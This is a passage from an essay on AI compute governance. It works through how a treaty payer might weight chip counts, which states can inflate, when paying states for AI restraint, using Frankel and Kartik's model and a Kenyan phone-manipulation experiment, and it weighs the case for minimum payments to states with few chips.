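The payer can also make the payment depend less on the count. Frankel and Kartik find that when people can manipulate data, such as credit scores or exam results, a decision-maker should commit to relying on it less than would seem best after seeing the data.

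Their main example translates easily to chips. Each state has a true capability *c* and a skill at gaming *g*. The two are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The payer puts a weight *b* on the measured input, and states game more when the weight is higher, so the measured input is *c* + *bg*. The payer wants the payment to match *c*. If it adds the right flat amount, its expected squared error is

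(1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴

The first term is the error from ignoring real differences between states, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming.

| Weight *b* | Real differences ignored | Gaming rewarded | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat payment) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A weight of 1 would be perfect if nobody gamed the count. Because states do, it is no better than paying everyone the same.

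A payer that noticed this might re-estimate the weight from the new data. When states respond to a weight of *b*, the weight that best fits their data is 1/(1 + *b*²). Starting from 1, the payer would move to 0.50, then 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settle at 0.68, where the weight best fits the data that states produce by gaming it.

But a weight of 0.59 is better still. At 0.68 the payer is already making the best use of its data, so lowering the weight slightly barely reduces accuracy. It also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. A weight of 0.59 is hard to stick to, though. Once states have responded to it, the best fit to their data is 0.74, and the payer will be tempted to raise the weight. States that expect this will pad more from the start. A treaty may be a good place to commit to 0.59, because changing the formula would need the members' consent.

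Competition between payers would make the promise not to use all the data harder to keep. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that underuses credit scores loses out to its rivals. If the United States and China bid separately for other countries' restraint, each would be under pressure to use all the data it had. A single fund would avoid this pressure.

In the example, this promise reduces the error only modestly, from 0.32 to 0.29. Most of the improvement comes from allowing for gaming at all. The result also assumes that capability and gaming skill are unrelated. If their correlation were 0.5, perhaps because rich countries are good at both, the error at the best weight would fall to about 0.15. If it were −0.5, as could happen if the states most eager to pad were wealthy but had few researchers, the error would rise to about 0.43.

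For a restraint payment, a weight of 0.59 is probably too high. The formula counts only inaccurate payments as a loss, but padding also means more states acquire real chips. If the payer considers a squared unit of padding half as bad as a squared unit of payment error, the best weight falls to 0.50. The weight should also be lower for inputs that are easier to inflate. If the effect of gaming on an input varied twice as much between states, the best weight on it would be about 0.42, and a weight of 1 would produce four times the error of a flat payment.

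### An experiment with phones in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this idea with about 1,500 Kenyans, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the app paid them to change one kind of behaviour, for example by offering 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could manipulate each measure. The number of texts they sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours.

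In later weeks, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use led it to predict, for example, that they had a high income. Some participants faced a standard statistical rule and others a rule that accounted for manipulation. To predict income, the second rule put almost three-quarters less weight on outgoing texts than the standard rule did, but only 13% less on outgoing calls. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

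The standard rule's error rose by 23% when participants could see its formula. The adjusted rule's error with a visible formula was only 9.3% above the standard rule's error with a hidden one. With both formulas visible, the adjusted rule's error was 11% lower on average, though the difference for income alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The visible-formula results are the relevant ones because a treaty's formula would be public.

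Researcher counts are easy to inflate, but a payer could keep them in the formula at a much lower weight than spending data would suggest. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that giving the most manipulable measures less weight worked better than dropping them, which sometimes made predictions worse because those measures still contained useful information.

The method is harder to apply to states than to phone users. The payer can't run weekly trials on governments, and they may respond differently when billions of dollars are at stake. Asking people to guess is a poor substitute. When the researchers surveyed 171 people, including academics and local staff, the guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. Market prices would be a better guide for chips, but not for AI researchers' affiliations.

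Even a rough estimate of manipulation costs may be worth using. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the work, includes a simulation designed to show how badly standard methods can fail. Once people manipulated their behaviour, the standard rule had a squared error of 3,961, compared with 1.9 for a rule based on the exact costs of manipulation. The second rule's error rose to 10.8 when its cost estimates were twice the true values and it ignored the links between behaviours.

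### A minimum payment for states with few chips

Reducing the weight on chips means that part of the payment does not depend on the chip count. At a weight of 0.59, a state with a measured count of zero would still receive 41% of the average payment, if gaming averages out to zero. Because a low count is imperfect evidence of low capability, the theory supports a minimum payment.

Another argument against a fixed baseline is that it would be unfair to countries that were poor on the base date. They would receive little for as long as the agreement lasted, even though they would be giving up the same future option as everyone else. Newcomers to a fishery can face similar treatment. The Pacific Fishery Management Council warned that boats entering after its 2006 control date might face different restrictions from those already there. A boat owner can heed that warning and stay out, but a country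 cannot choose to have developed earlier.

Leaving these states out would also let developers avoid the agreement by moving their work there, because a country with almost no chips of its own can still host a foreign company's data centre.

The first objection to a minimum payment is its cost. Paying 150 states $100 million each would cost $15 billion a year, about twice the yearly price of the $140 billion option calculated earlier. Most of those states had no realistic chance of reaching the frontier, so the money would prevent very little, and a state could spend it on chips. The European Union's 27 members could also claim 27 minimum payments, while a single country of the same size could claim only one.

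A minimum payment can reduce small states' incentive to pad their chip counts, depending on how it is combined with the per-chip payment. If every state receives $5 million plus $1,000 per chip, an extra chip still earns $1,000. If a state instead receives whichever is larger, $5 million or $1,000 per chip, its payment doesn't rise until it has more than 5,000 chips, so a state with 1,000 would have to buy over 4,000 more to raise its payment. The second design is cheaper and removes the incentive for the smallest states, although states with close to 5,000 chips would still have one.

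The Kenyan experiment used a similar floor together with a cap. Participants in a week's challenge received at least 50 shillings and at most 1,000, whatever the formula produced (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, online appendix). The floor was meant to give everyone something for taking part.

A minimum restraint payment could serve the same purpose. In return, a state would report its chip imports, admit inspectors and refuse to host frontier training for anyone else. Even a state without chips can meet these terms, and the payer could stop paying if the state broke them.
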